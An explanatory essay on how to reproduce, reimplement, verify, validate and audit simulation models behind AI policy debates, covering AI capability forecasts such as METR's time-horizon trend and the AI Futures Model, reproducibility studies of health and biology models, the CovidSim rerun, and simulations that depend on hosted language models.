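# Reproducing and auditing the simulation models behind AI governance decisions

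## The models, the decisions they inform, and what checking them means

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates outcomes from stated rules and inputs, usually many times with different inputs. Governments have long used such models in transport, public health and economics, as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. More recently, researchers have built them to forecast when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast the systems will improve after that. Other researchers use AI systems to simulate how a population would react to a new policy. Arguments about AI policy rely on the results. Policymakers seldom build the models themselves, so people other than the builders need to be able to check them. Checking ranges from rerunning the original program to judging whether its output is good enough for the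 decision at hand.

On 15 April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber attacks, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited an estimate by the government's AI Security Institute that "frontier model capabilities" are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They asked firms to expect rapid increases over the next year and to plan accordingly.

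The institute explained its estimates a month later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It keeps a suite of hacking tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, within a fixed limit on text. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period. In November 2025 the curve showed this task length doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The source of the ministers' rounder figure of four months is unclear. It may reflect an internal update after newer models beat the trend. The institute did publish a four-month figure,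 but for software tasks measured by METR, a research non-profit.

In the letter, the length of tasks in one narrow cyber suite was taken to represent the capabilities of frontier models in general, and a fit to past results was used as a basis for next year's plans. The institute cautions that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Ofcom, the communications regulator, then passed the findings and the ministers' concerns to operators of essential services, and wrote that frontier models "will continue to advance quickly". The forecast may well be right, but checking it requires separate answers on whether the arithmetic is correct, whether the tasks measure the right thing, whether extending the curve is justified, and whether the ministers' request depends on the number at all.

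### How guesses become a probability

The basic quantity in that case, and in most of the models below, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR fits a two-parameter logistic curve to a system's results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and b are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b), is calculated from the same two parameters, which is why METR warns that it is not a fully independent estimate.

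A small invented model illustrates what simulation adds. Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 5 hours today, and we want to know when the horizon will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is a 32-fold increase, or five doublings. If each doubling takes d months, the wait is 5d months. The doubling time d is a parameter, a number that the modeller sets or estimates. Our modeller does not know d and judges every value between 4 and 8 months equally likely.

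A Monte Carlo run is one pass of the program with the inputs drawn at random from such stated distributions. Drawing 4.5 months for d gives a wait of 22.5 months, and drawing 7 gives 35. Ten thousand runs give waits between 20 and 40 months, with a median of 30. In about 2,000 of them, d is below 4.8 months, so the wait is under 24 months. The modeller therefore reports a 20% chance of month-long tasks within two years.

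The 20% comes from carrying the modeller's guess about d through a multiplication, so it is not a measurement. If the guess had been 4 to 6 months, the same program would have printed 40%. More runs would not help much. With ten thousand runs, the random error is already about 0.4 of a percentage point, and a million would only give the consequences of the same guess to another decimal place. The model also treats the starting horizon as known, although it is uncertain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, or 21 months if a doubling takes six months.

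Models in use have many more parameters, and their authors often fill them in the same way. In the code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, which implements a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the user enters an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value for each parameter, and the program treats the three as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. The user can also set how strongly parameters move together. When they rise and fall together, very early and very late dates both become more common, because independent draws tend to pair a fast value for one parameter with a middling value for another, which partly cancels the extremes.

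Modellers also face structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the equations rather than the numbers in them. The small model assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the first took 6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, five doublings would need about 25 months instead of 30, and drawing d at random, however many times, would not reveal the difference. In sensitivity analysis, modellers change inputs or assumptions to measure how much the result moves.

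### Five kinds of check

Now suppose the programmer typed the wrong logarithm by mistake. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of 32, which is 5, but the program takes the natural logarithm, which is about 3.47. This makes every wait too short, and the modeller publishes a 73% chance of month-long tasks within two years, when the written description implies 20%.

Reproduction means getting the published results again from the authors' own code and inputs. If an outsider downloads the program, runs it and also gets 73%, the reproduction succeeds. This shows that the authors did not mistype the result or quietly use other inputs. It cannot reveal the logarithm, because the outsider's run uses the same one.

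Reimplementation means writing the model afresh from its description and comparing the results. For example, a second programmer reads "five doublings, each taking between 4 and 8 months", writes new code and gets 20%. The original program gives a different result, so something is wrong, but finding the error takes further work. If the authors then correct the logarithm in the original program, both programs give 20%.

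This kind of agreement covers only the settings that someone tried. For example, the description might also include an option for a chip shortage that slows the trend after a chosen date, while the authors' code reads this option but never uses it. The programs would still agree perfectly with the option off, which is the default. Finding the fault requires verification, which means checking that all of the code does what its description says, not just the parts that produce the published result.

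Once the option is repaired, the code matches the description line for line, but whether the model is any good is still open. Validation means checking that a model represents the world well enough for its intended use, so the answer depends heavily on that use. If the use is to track how quickly AI improves at software tasks, counting doublings may be enough. If an employer wants to know when it can hand month-long projects to an AI system, METR's own list of limitations is discouraging: some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, the tasks in its suite are self-contained while most month-long work involves other people, and horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. One common test of validity is the backcast, in which the modeller runs the model over past dates and compares its output with what is known. For the small model, that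 would mean starting from the horizons of 2023 and checking whether it reproduces those of 2025.

An audit is an examination by someone other than the model's makers, against stated criteria, with recorded findings. The result depends on the criteria, so the word "audited" means little to a reader who doesn't know them. The small model could pass a backcast and suit its purpose but still fail an audit if one criterion is that every input must have a documented source and nobody can say who chose the range of 4 to 8 months, or why. An auditor who required only that the code run and return the published number would have passed the version with the wrong logarithm.

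Researchers disagree on this vocabulary. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), which argues for stricter standards in AI research, uses "replicability" only for work by a different team using its own materials in the original set-up, and "reproducibility" only for work by a different team using a changed method or dataset. Rerunning the original team's code is neither under these definitions. According to the paper, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, once used the same definitions but later changed them. A reader told that others have reproduced a modeller's result therefore still needs to know what those others did.

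### The models and what they are for

The oldest group of models estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, and when developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report (Bio Anchors) based the requirement on estimates of the computation needed to train a human brain, and treated better algorithms as equivalent to extra computation. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to a survey of such methods in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that builds a competing model, so it has a stake in these comparisons, although it is fairly generous to the other models.

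Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the idea of a training requirement and added a feedback loop. It splits AI research into many tasks, estimates the gap between automating 20% of them and automating all of them, and lets the automated share speed up further progress. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data on both, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

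GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, has the same two parts. It bases the requirement on the brain, and it uses an economist's growth equation to calculate how much research effort improves software. With its median parameters, it projects AGI in 2034.

METR's trend is the simplest of the set and barely a simulation. It is a line fitted to the time horizons of successive AI systems, which have doubled every six or seven months over the long run. METR extended the line to forecast that AI systems could complete month-long tasks by about 2030. The trend was meant to estimate a rate of improvement, not to predict when jobs would be automated.

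*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. It drew on a timelines model that estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. With median parameters, the model forecast 2027 to 2028. Outside critics later found errors in the model.

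The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025. It starts from METR's trend and adjusts for slower growth in computation, for AI speeding up its own development, and for doublings that get easier or harder. It then models progress from automated coding through automated research to superintelligence. The comparable median moved to 2032. The project attributes this mostly to changes in how it modelled the automation of research, and less to new evidence about AI.

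Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, adjusts its output by judgement after running it. With his own parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it leaves out. The model also gave a 43% chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within three years, and he raised this to 60%. He had done much the same with the earlier model, whose median was December 2028 when his own was 2030. These corrections seem sensible, and he publishes them, but someone who reproduced the code perfectly would still not obtain his forecast, because it depends partly on judgements made outside the code.

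Simulations of populations by language-model agents have a different purpose, which is to estimate how a group would respond to an event or a policy. A developer assigns the roles of group members to many copies of a language model and observes their collective response. Luo and colleagues give the example of a crowd at a large event, which planners could simulate to find weak points in an evacuation plan. They also explain that validation is hard because a policy that nobody adopts has no real outcome to compare with the simulation.

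### How far the models have reached

Claims about the influence of such models tend to conflate three things. An official document may cite a number from a model. The number may inform a decision by shaping what officials attend to or how urgently they act. Or it may justify the decision. As a rough test, the number justifies the decision if the stated reasons would no longer support the decision without it.

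Citation is the easiest to document. A Federal Reserve staff note (July 2026) includes a table of METR's time horizons, among them 4.88 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.98 hours for Opus 4.6. The table comes with a warning that it omits the confidence intervals, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was wider than the difference between those two entries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers explained that it would focus on what can be measured today because AI's future impact is uncertain. According to the trade publication AI News, the paper states that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months for six years. Citing the trend as a record of the past requires much less support than using it to make a forecast.

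On 17 September 2025 Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, testified at the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) hearing. He said that METR had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, that OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out tasks that take engineers 2 hours 17 minutes, and that "if this trend continues" agents were two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, from a full working day. His arithmetic is right, but his spoken testimony left out the success rate. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the system fails half the time on tasks of that length. Hammond concluded from the trend and much else that the government should monitor frontier AI in real time. The model informed his advice, but the advice would be reasonable at almost any doubling time.

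The best-known case rests on limited evidence. Axios' *First look* (2026) and others have reported that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. The reports are based on his May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter *AI #117*. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in jobs, whereas *AI 2027* predicts faster change. The interview shows only that a senior official read the scenario and took its subject seriously.

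Even that is only loosely connected to the simulation. The scenario drew on wargames and expert feedback as well as extrapolated trends, according to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2027*, one of its authors wrote that they had formed their views on timelines, and mostly finished writing, before METR published its graph. The AI Futures Project has since started making recommendations, and in July 2026 it proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience would probably not listen.

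Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE bear on these cases only indirectly, through later forecasters who adopted their treatment of computation. Luo and colleagues write that policymakers have adopted agent simulations as useful tools, but later in the same paper they write that adoption is likely to be slow, especially at the visible federal level, where politicians fear being blamed for a faulty model. The second statement seems more reliable because the paper gives reasons for it.

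None of these cases is one of justification, and none involves a law or binding rule that rests on a simulation alone. The ministers' letter comes closest, since Kendall and Jarvis gave the four-month doubling time as a reason to prepare. But they asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings, and said these are the same measures recommended against traditional threats. They could have made every request without citing the doubling time, though with less urgency.

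In other fields, too, it is easy to overstate how much a paper did to justify a policy. European governments set a ceiling on public debt of 60% of national income in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so that figure cannot have come from *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper whose calculations later proved faulty. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams nevertheless repeat the argument that the eurozone used the paper to support a later treaty imposing the 60% limit. The paper may still have helped build political support for austerity.

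A figure that isn't used to justify a decision when it is first presented can still matter later. Luo and colleagues warn that a simulation's output can acquire institutional authority once it enters a policy record, and that modellers may eventually calibrate new models against it. A mild form of this problem already exists with time horizons. The Federal Reserve's table, compiled after METR revised its measurements, lists GPT-5's horizon as 3.38 hours, while the record of the House hearing still lists it as 2 hours 17 minutes.

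## Obtaining the code and rerunning it

To reproduce METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5, an outsider would first have to choose between the original and revised figures, then find the code and data METR was using when it published the chosen one. Rerunning a simulation starts the same way. Most of the working time then goes into reconstructing what the authors did, and the run itself may need little attention.

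### From a published figure to a comparison

Modellers usually keep their code in a repository, an online folder that stores every change to the files. Because the contents keep changing, the repository's address does not show which version they ran. Each saved version has its own identifier, and an outsider needs the identifier of the one that produced the published result. Janssen, Pritchard and Lee (2020), in *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models*, reject a bare link to GitHub, a widely used host, for this reason and because the owner can delete a repository at will. They want authors to deposit a frozen copy in an archive that gives it a permanent identifier. If the authors have not done so, an outsider can use the last version saved before the publication date, but should state in the write-up of the rerun that this choice is a guess.

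An outsider also needs permission to reuse the code, because without a licence they can read it but have no clear right to copy or change it. Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, reran eight published models of health services. Discrete-event models step from one event to the next, for example from a patient's arrival to a bed becoming free. Four of the eight had no licence, and the team had to ask the authors to add one.

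The outsider next lists every input the program reads: parameter values, data files, spreadsheets, command-line options, and anything it downloads during the run. The outsider then compares this list with the values in the paper. In half of the health models the two disagreed, often by enough to change the results substantially. When that happens, it is best to run the code as supplied before correcting anything, and to report both results, because a rerun with unreported corrections no longer shows what the original code does.

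A program also depends on a programming language, an operating system and a set of packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs. A new version of a package can break the program or, worse, change its output without any error message. Careful authors list the exact version of every package, or supply a container, which bundles the program with the software it needs. Only two of the eight health models came with a complete list of packages, and none with all the versions. Heather and colleagues recreated software of the right age for the Python models, including one that needed a now-unsupported version of Python. They could not do this for the R models, so they used current versions and changed the code where it broke.

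A computer makes its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed, code, inputs and software, a program should draw the same numbers in the same order and return exactly the same result. A common exception is a program that splits its work between several processors, because the order in which they finish can affect the result. The record should therefore include the number of parallel threads as well as the seed. Three of the health models had no seeds, so the team could not tell whether a difference from the published result was due to chance or to a fault in the code.

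A short trial with a few draws will reveal most missing files and packages before the full run. If the program can also run with every parameter fixed at its central value, that output is worth comparing first because it involves no chance, so any mismatch points to the wrong version, input or software. Computing time for the health models ranged from seconds for one to several hours or days for four. Heather and colleagues kept a logbook of the time they spent and every obstacle they met, which is useful because a rerun that needed thirty changes to the code is a different finding from one that needed none.

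Last, the outsider compares the output with the published figures. At least two members of the health team agreed which tables, charts and numbers to reproduce, and they archived the list before they began. The team judged by consensus whether each result matched, and describes that judgement as subjective. For a published probability, the outsider can make the comparison less subjective by setting the permitted difference before anyone sees the output. Otherwise, someone who wants the rerun to succeed can decide that 28% is close enough to 30%.

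### How far two honest runs can differ

If a rerun uses the original seed and an unchanged environment, its results may differ from the published ones only by rounding. A tolerance is for the common case where the seed is missing or new software draws the random numbers differently.

Suppose a modeller publishes a probability of 30% from 10,000 Monte Carlo runs. Each run either produces the event or does not, so a single run has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The share of runs with the event has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of runs. Its square root is the standard error:

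√(0.21 / 10,000) = 0.0046, or 0.46 of a percentage point.

The rerun has an error of the same size, independent of the original's. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of the difference between the two results is √2 × 0.46, or 0.65 of a point. The difference is normally distributed, so a faithful rerun will differ from the original by more than 1.96 standard errors, about 1.3 percentage points, only 5% of the time. With 1,000 runs on each side, the standard error is 1.45 points for each result and 2.05 for the difference, which raises this limit to about 4 points. A rerun that gives 33% therefore needs an explanation if the model used 10,000 runs, but not if it used 1,000.

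When the two sides use different numbers of runs, n₁ and n₂, the formula is

tolerance = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

The outsider cannot make up for a small number of runs in the original study by doing more. If the published result came from 1,000 runs, increasing the outsider's runs from 1,000 to a million only lowers the tolerance from 4 percentage points to 2.8, because the error in the published number remains. Rounding adds to that error, since a published "30%" could be anything from 29.5% to 30.5%.

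A paper with many figures needs a wider tolerance for each. If someone compares twenty independent figures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one falls outside its tolerance by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%, they need to test each figure at the 0.25% level, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.0 and the tolerance in the first example from 1.3 points to 2. Figures from the same runs tend to move together, so this correction makes the tolerance somewhat too wide.

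The n in the formula is the number of independent runs, which is easy to confuse with the number of people in a model that simulates individuals. A program may follow millions of people through an epidemic, but they infect one another, so their outcomes aren't independent and each run counts as one observation. Using the population size as n would make the tolerance far too small. For such a model, the outsider has to repeat the entire simulation with different seeds and measure how much the results vary.

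This kind of tolerance allows only for chance variation. With 10,000 runs, a fault that shifts the answer from 30% to 30.5% will usually fall within it. Replacing one package with another may also change the answer by an amount that no formula predicts.

### How often reruns succeed

Outsiders usually can't compare a rerun with a simulation's published results because they can't get the code. Janssen and colleagues collected 7,500 articles, from more than 1,500 journals, on models that simulate individual people, animals or firms. They found available code for 840 of them, or 11.2%, though the share had been rising and reached about 18% for articles from 2018. Only 236 articles had their code in a permanent archive. Another 142 relied on personal websites or file-sharing services such as Dropbox, where the code may not last. Code was available for 45.6% of articles in the *Journal of Artificial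 Societies and Social Simulation*, which recommends sharing it, but for none of the 183 articles in *Physica A*.

Many authors promise to share their code on request. Janssen and colleagues emailed all the corresponding authors in their database, and fewer than 1% of the emails received a reply. Some of those who replied no longer had the code. The mass mailing also explained the project and gave advice on archiving, so a specific question from someone trying to run a particular model might get more replies. The curators of BioModels, a public library of biological models, asked such questions about 90 models and received replies about 27 of them.

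Janssen and colleagues recorded whether code was available but did not run it. Heather and colleagues started from eight models whose code was already public, allowed themselves up to 40 hours on each, and could write missing code and consult the original authors. They reproduced four models completely, two in under four hours each and two in 12 to 15. They spent 18 to 28 hours on each of the other four and reproduced only part of the results, from one in eight to 16 in 17. Eight models are too few for a reliable rate, but the study is unusually thorough, and it shows how much the rate depends on the definition of success. Although only half the models were reproduced completely, 49 of the 63 individual tables, charts and numbers were reproduced. Only one model would have met the standard of a journal badge that allows only minor troubleshooting in a reasonable time.

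The largest of these studies, *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues, 2021), mostly tested reimplementation rather than rerunning. For 389 of its 455 models of biological processes, the BioModels curators typed in the equations from the article. They reproduced 233 of the 455 directly (51%), another 40 after correcting apparent mistakes themselves, and 13 with help from the models' authors. They could not reproduce the remaining 169 (37%). The authors had supplied files for only 66 models, and 37 of those (56%) worked directly, which is surprisingly little better than the 51% for all models.

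Tiwari and colleagues were also lenient. They counted a model as reproduced if it matched one main figure from its article, and they spent about a week on each model on average. Their sample was not random, and curators were less likely to select models that initially looked hopeless, so Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher. The models are deterministic, so chance can't explain the failures.

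A model whose results were once reproduced can also fail to reproduce them later. A later paper, *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, describes efforts to run the library's curated models, which curators had already checked, on five simulation programs. Many of the models, but not all, worked on more than one program, and only after many fixes and updates.

### Why they fail

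Attempts to reproduce a model most often fail because authors leave something out. Seven of the eight health studies compared scenarios, such as different staffing levels, and six of those seven omitted the code for them, often supplying only the basic case. Five lacked code for some of the outputs, and only one included everything needed to produce its tables and figures. Among the biological models, Tiwari and colleagues identified a cause for 99 of the 169 failures. Of these 99, 52 lacked parameter values, 44 lacked starting conditions, and 36 had inconsistent equations. Some had more than one defect.

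Other failures arise because the article and the code contradict each other. The mistakes that the BioModels curators could correct included a minus sign in place of a plus, a value of 0.01 where the model needed 0.001, and a concentration in micromoles that should have been in nanomoles, a thousandfold error. A contradiction is more worrying than an omission because the published result may rest on a number the authors never meant to use. An outsider often can't tell whether the mistake is in the article, where it doesn't affect the result, or in the code.

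Other reruns fail because packages have changed or old languages have lost support. One of the health studies had offered its model as a web application, which disappeared when the hosting site shut down. Sometimes the program runs, but nobody can tell which part of its output the article used. One health model produced two spreadsheets that covered the same quantities but sometimes gave different values. Tiwari and colleagues never found out what was wrong with 70 of the 169 biological models.

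Nearly all of these problems come from bad record-keeping. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that a model's conclusion is false, although it means the conclusion can't be checked. General checklists for sharing code do not seem to predict whether a rerun will succeed. Five of the health models met exactly a quarter of the essential criteria in one such framework, yet the share of their results that could be reproduced ranged from one in eight to all of them. A few specific things mattered much more, especially correct parameters and code for every scenario.

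### CovidSim

The best-known rerun of a policy model concerns the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which used a simulation now called CovidSim to compare ways of slowing the epidemic. The results suggested that up to half a million people could die in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing, and commentators have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that followed, according to the University of Cambridge. The government had other models. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, a 2020 paper that examined the same model, says only that the national response was "widely reported" to have followed mainly from Imperial's work.

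For seven weeks after Imperial published its report, including the start of the lockdown, outsiders could read the report but not run the program. John Carmack, a video-game developer who helped to clean up the code, tweeted that it had been a single C file of 15,000 lines; his tweets are preserved in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. A reorganised version was public by 6 May. That day, Jones (2020) posted *Accuracy of COVID modeling code* to a mailing list on system safety, asking people with the right expertise to review the code.

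Once critics could read the code for Imperial's coronavirus simulation, they complained about it. *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) quotes a blogger who found the code "horrible", though he thought such faults normal for scientists who do not specialise in software. A more serious complaint was that the program could give different results for the same simulated epidemic. A team at the University of Edinburgh reported on the project's public issue list that a faster way of storing and loading data tables had changed the predicted death toll after 80 days by around 80,000, although it should not have affected the results. Imperial's developers replied that they knew of small inconsistencies of this kind and had long considered them acceptable in a model with so much randomness.

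That reply is partly right. In a random model two runs are supposed to differ, and the average over many runs can be sound even if no single run is repeatable. But a program that gives different results from the same seed is very hard to check, because a programmer who changes a line cannot tell whether the change affected the output or the output would have differed anyway. Many simulations take all their random numbers from one sequence, so a single extra draw early on shifts every later one, and a harmless change can look like a serious bug or hide one. The argument about averages also fitted Report 9 badly, because the team had taken each figure from a single run.

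Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the public version. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a project in which a reviewer runs the authors' code and publishes a certificate describing what happened. He and a colleague, Kacper Kornet, repeated all the simulations on the high-performance computer of their department, DAMTP. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes from it at length.

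Each run wrote a file of results, which Eglen condensed into two summary files with scripts Ferguson had supplied. These were identical to the files Ferguson had generated from the same public code, and they produced the same tables when Eglen pasted them into Ferguson's spreadsheet. His results differed slightly from the figures printed in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial gives three reasons for the differences: the new code's results no longer varied when the seed was fixed, the population files were slightly different, and each new result was an average of ten runs rather than a single run.

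The rerun showed that the public code, run with the supplied files on another institution's computer, does what Imperial said it did and supports the report's main findings. This answered the suspicion that the March results were accidents caused by unstable software, at least for the scenarios in the report. The rerun couldn't show that the March code was free of faults, because Eglen ran a reorganised later version. Imperial's summary does not break down the 5% by its three causes or mention a tolerance set beforehand, and the random error in the original results can't be estimated from a single run. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, as both Cambridge and Chawla point out, so a model with badly wrong assumptions about how people behave in a lockdown would have received the same certificate.

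Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues used the original program for *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* and reproduced Report 9 exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine, and did not pursue the matter because Imperial no longer supported that version. The exact match is better evidence that the printed figures came from the March code than the certificate is, and the failure on Linux suggests that the critics were right to call the code fragile. Neither rerun tested whether the model's 940 input parameters had sensible values.

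Imperial prepared some of its later work much better for reproduction. Its study of restrictions in eleven European countries came with all the code and a working container, and *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020) describes the reproduction, which took several hours of computing, as straightforward. A day later, Eglen checked a report on the United States that used the same code. The results were only "qualitatively similar", and he attributed the differences to randomness (*CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, Eglen, 2020). The documentation for Imperial College London's *CovidSim* explains that the model's repository now has a folder of files for reproducing the tables in Report 9.

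### What is public for the AI models

The AI forecasting models are fairly open, but in different ways, and the material available to readers is not always enough to rerun them.

| Model | Code | Inputs | Software environment | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Public repository with a licence | A separate Google spreadsheet, which the user copies and edits | Set up with Poetry, a tool for installing packages | 692 saved changes, no numbered release |
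| AI Futures Model | Interactive website; the announcement names no repository | Adjustable on the website; the two lead forecasters use different values | On the website, nothing for the user to install | Dated announcement with corrections noted in the text |
| METR's simpler model | The write-up names a notebook, a file that mixes code with text | Ranges printed in the write-up | Not described in the write-up | Dated February 2026, with no version given for the notebook |

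Of the three, the Full Takeoff Model comes closest to the procedure above. Epoch AI gives the commands for installing it, for a single run with best-guess values and for a Monte Carlo analysis. The instructions open with a warning that the code is a work in progress and that the developers do not recommend looking at it for now. An outsider can record the identifier of the saved state and start with the best-guess run. The main weakness is that the parameters are in a spreadsheet outside the repository, so the history of the code does not record changes to them. The values may have changed since a forecast was published, so the outsider should save a dated file of the ones used. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers see the results in a browser and report problems through the repository.

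The AI Futures Model's website explains the equations and lets anyone change the assumptions and see how the forecast changes. Most readers would get less from a code repository. But the model apparently runs on the project's server, so visitors cannot save or inspect the program, or be sure it hasn't changed since last month. If the site closes, the model will become unavailable, as the health study's web application did, and anyone who wants an independent copy will have to rebuild it from the explanation.

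The announcement has also changed. The AI Futures Project published it at the end of December 2025 and corrected two charts and the accompanying text on 8 January, which moved the new model's dates for a superhuman coder back slightly and slowed its takeoff a little. The project marked both corrections, but an outsider working from a saved copy of the first version would still fail to match the current model and could waste days looking for an error that the project had already fixed.

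METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, presents an eight-parameter model meant to be easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, which has 33. Kwa prints the equations and the range of almost every input, says the work took about 15 hours, and warns readers not to put much weight on the exact dates. The model is unusually easy to check, but the note reports some results inconsistently, so no rerun can match all the published figures. The introduction gives the median date for automating 99% of AI research as late 2032, while a later list of observations gives mid-2032. The introduction also puts the efficiency gain in most simulations at 1,000-fold to 10 million-fold, but the list raises the upper end to 100 million-fold for what seems to be the same quantity. These discrepancies may be left over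 from an earlier run.

There is also a small gap in the inputs. Kwa draws each parameter from a triangular distribution, which needs a minimum, a maximum and a peak, but the text gives only the minimum and maximum. The peak may well be halfway between them, and the notebook should show whether it is. His graphs each show 40 trajectories. If half of them reach some milestone by 2032, the formula above gives a tolerance of 22 percentage points for a fresh set of 40, so the graphs show the shape of the forecast but are nearly useless for testing a rerun. Unless the notebook fixes the random seed, the comparison needs a larger sample.

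The superseded timelines model behind *AI 2027* also has a public GitHub repository, timelines-takeoff-ai-2027, so outside critics could read the program as well as its description.

### Simulations that depend on a hosted language model

All of these forecasting models are ordinary programs, which someone with enough patience can usually get running again. The simulated populations that Luo and colleagues discuss are harder to rerun because they depend on a language model. The program writes a description of each person and their situation, sends it over the internet to the language model, and uses the reply to decide what that person does. If a company offers the model only as an online service, the researchers' repository holds the descriptions, the rules and the totals, but not the model itself, which stays on the company's computers.

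When the company withdraws the model, an outsider may have the exact code, inputs, packages and seeds and still be unable to run the program. The authors can't prevent this by archiving the model, because they have no copy of it. A model can also change without anyone noticing. Providers often let users request a model by a general name that refers to whichever version is current, so after an update the old program runs without an error but uses a different model. Authors can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, and recording it with the date of every run.

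Rerunning the code with a newer model in place of the withdrawn one is a new experiment rather than a reproduction. Suppose 30% of residents ignored an evacuation order in a simulation with the old model, and the same code with its successor gives 45%. The original study may contain a mistake, or the new model may portray people differently, and without the old model nobody can tell which. Agreement between the two results would be more informative, since it would suggest that the finding does not depend on one model.

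Researchers can save every request and reply. An outsider can then feed the saved replies to the rest of the program and check that it produces the published figure, which would expose errors in counting or in the rules. But the saved replies cover only the situations that arose in the original runs. A new seed, a larger crowd or a different evacuation route produces requests that have no saved reply. A planner usually needs these new runs to check whether the conclusion holds for a slightly different policy.

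Another option is a model whose developers publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers can archive those weights or identify them exactly, and run the model on their own machines. An exact match is still not guaranteed, because small rounding differences between processors may change a word in a reply, and everything the simulated person does afterwards can depend on that word. But an outsider can repeat the whole simulation many times and measure the variation. The model may be less capable, which matters if the hosted one imitated people better. A research team might reasonably accept that risk for an exploratory study. For a simulation that officials will consult for years, losing the ability to rerun it seems the greater danger.

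## Rebuilding a model from its written description

When a model's code is unavailable or won't run, an outside auditor can still rewrite the model from its description. This is slower than rerunning the code, but it can expose errors that a rerun would repeat. However, a mismatch in results is harder to interpret, because the original code may be wrong, the description may be incomplete, or the auditor may have made a mistake.

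### From text to program

The auditor first collects the rules from the article, its appendices and its captions: what the program keeps track of, how it starts, what happens in which order, which equation governs each event, when the run stops and what the program counts at the end. The auditor then tries to turn each rule into code. A computer needs an instruction for every case, so the auditor has to make up rules to fill gaps that a reader would pass over.

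The description of the small model from the first section, "five doublings, each taking between 4 and 8 months", has a gap like this. A programmer could draw one doubling time per run and use it for all five doublings, which gives a 20% chance of month-long tasks within two years. The programmer could also draw a new time for each doubling. Slow doublings then tend to offset fast ones, and the chance drops to about 0.8%. The median wait is 30 months either way, so an auditor who compared only the medians would miss the difference.

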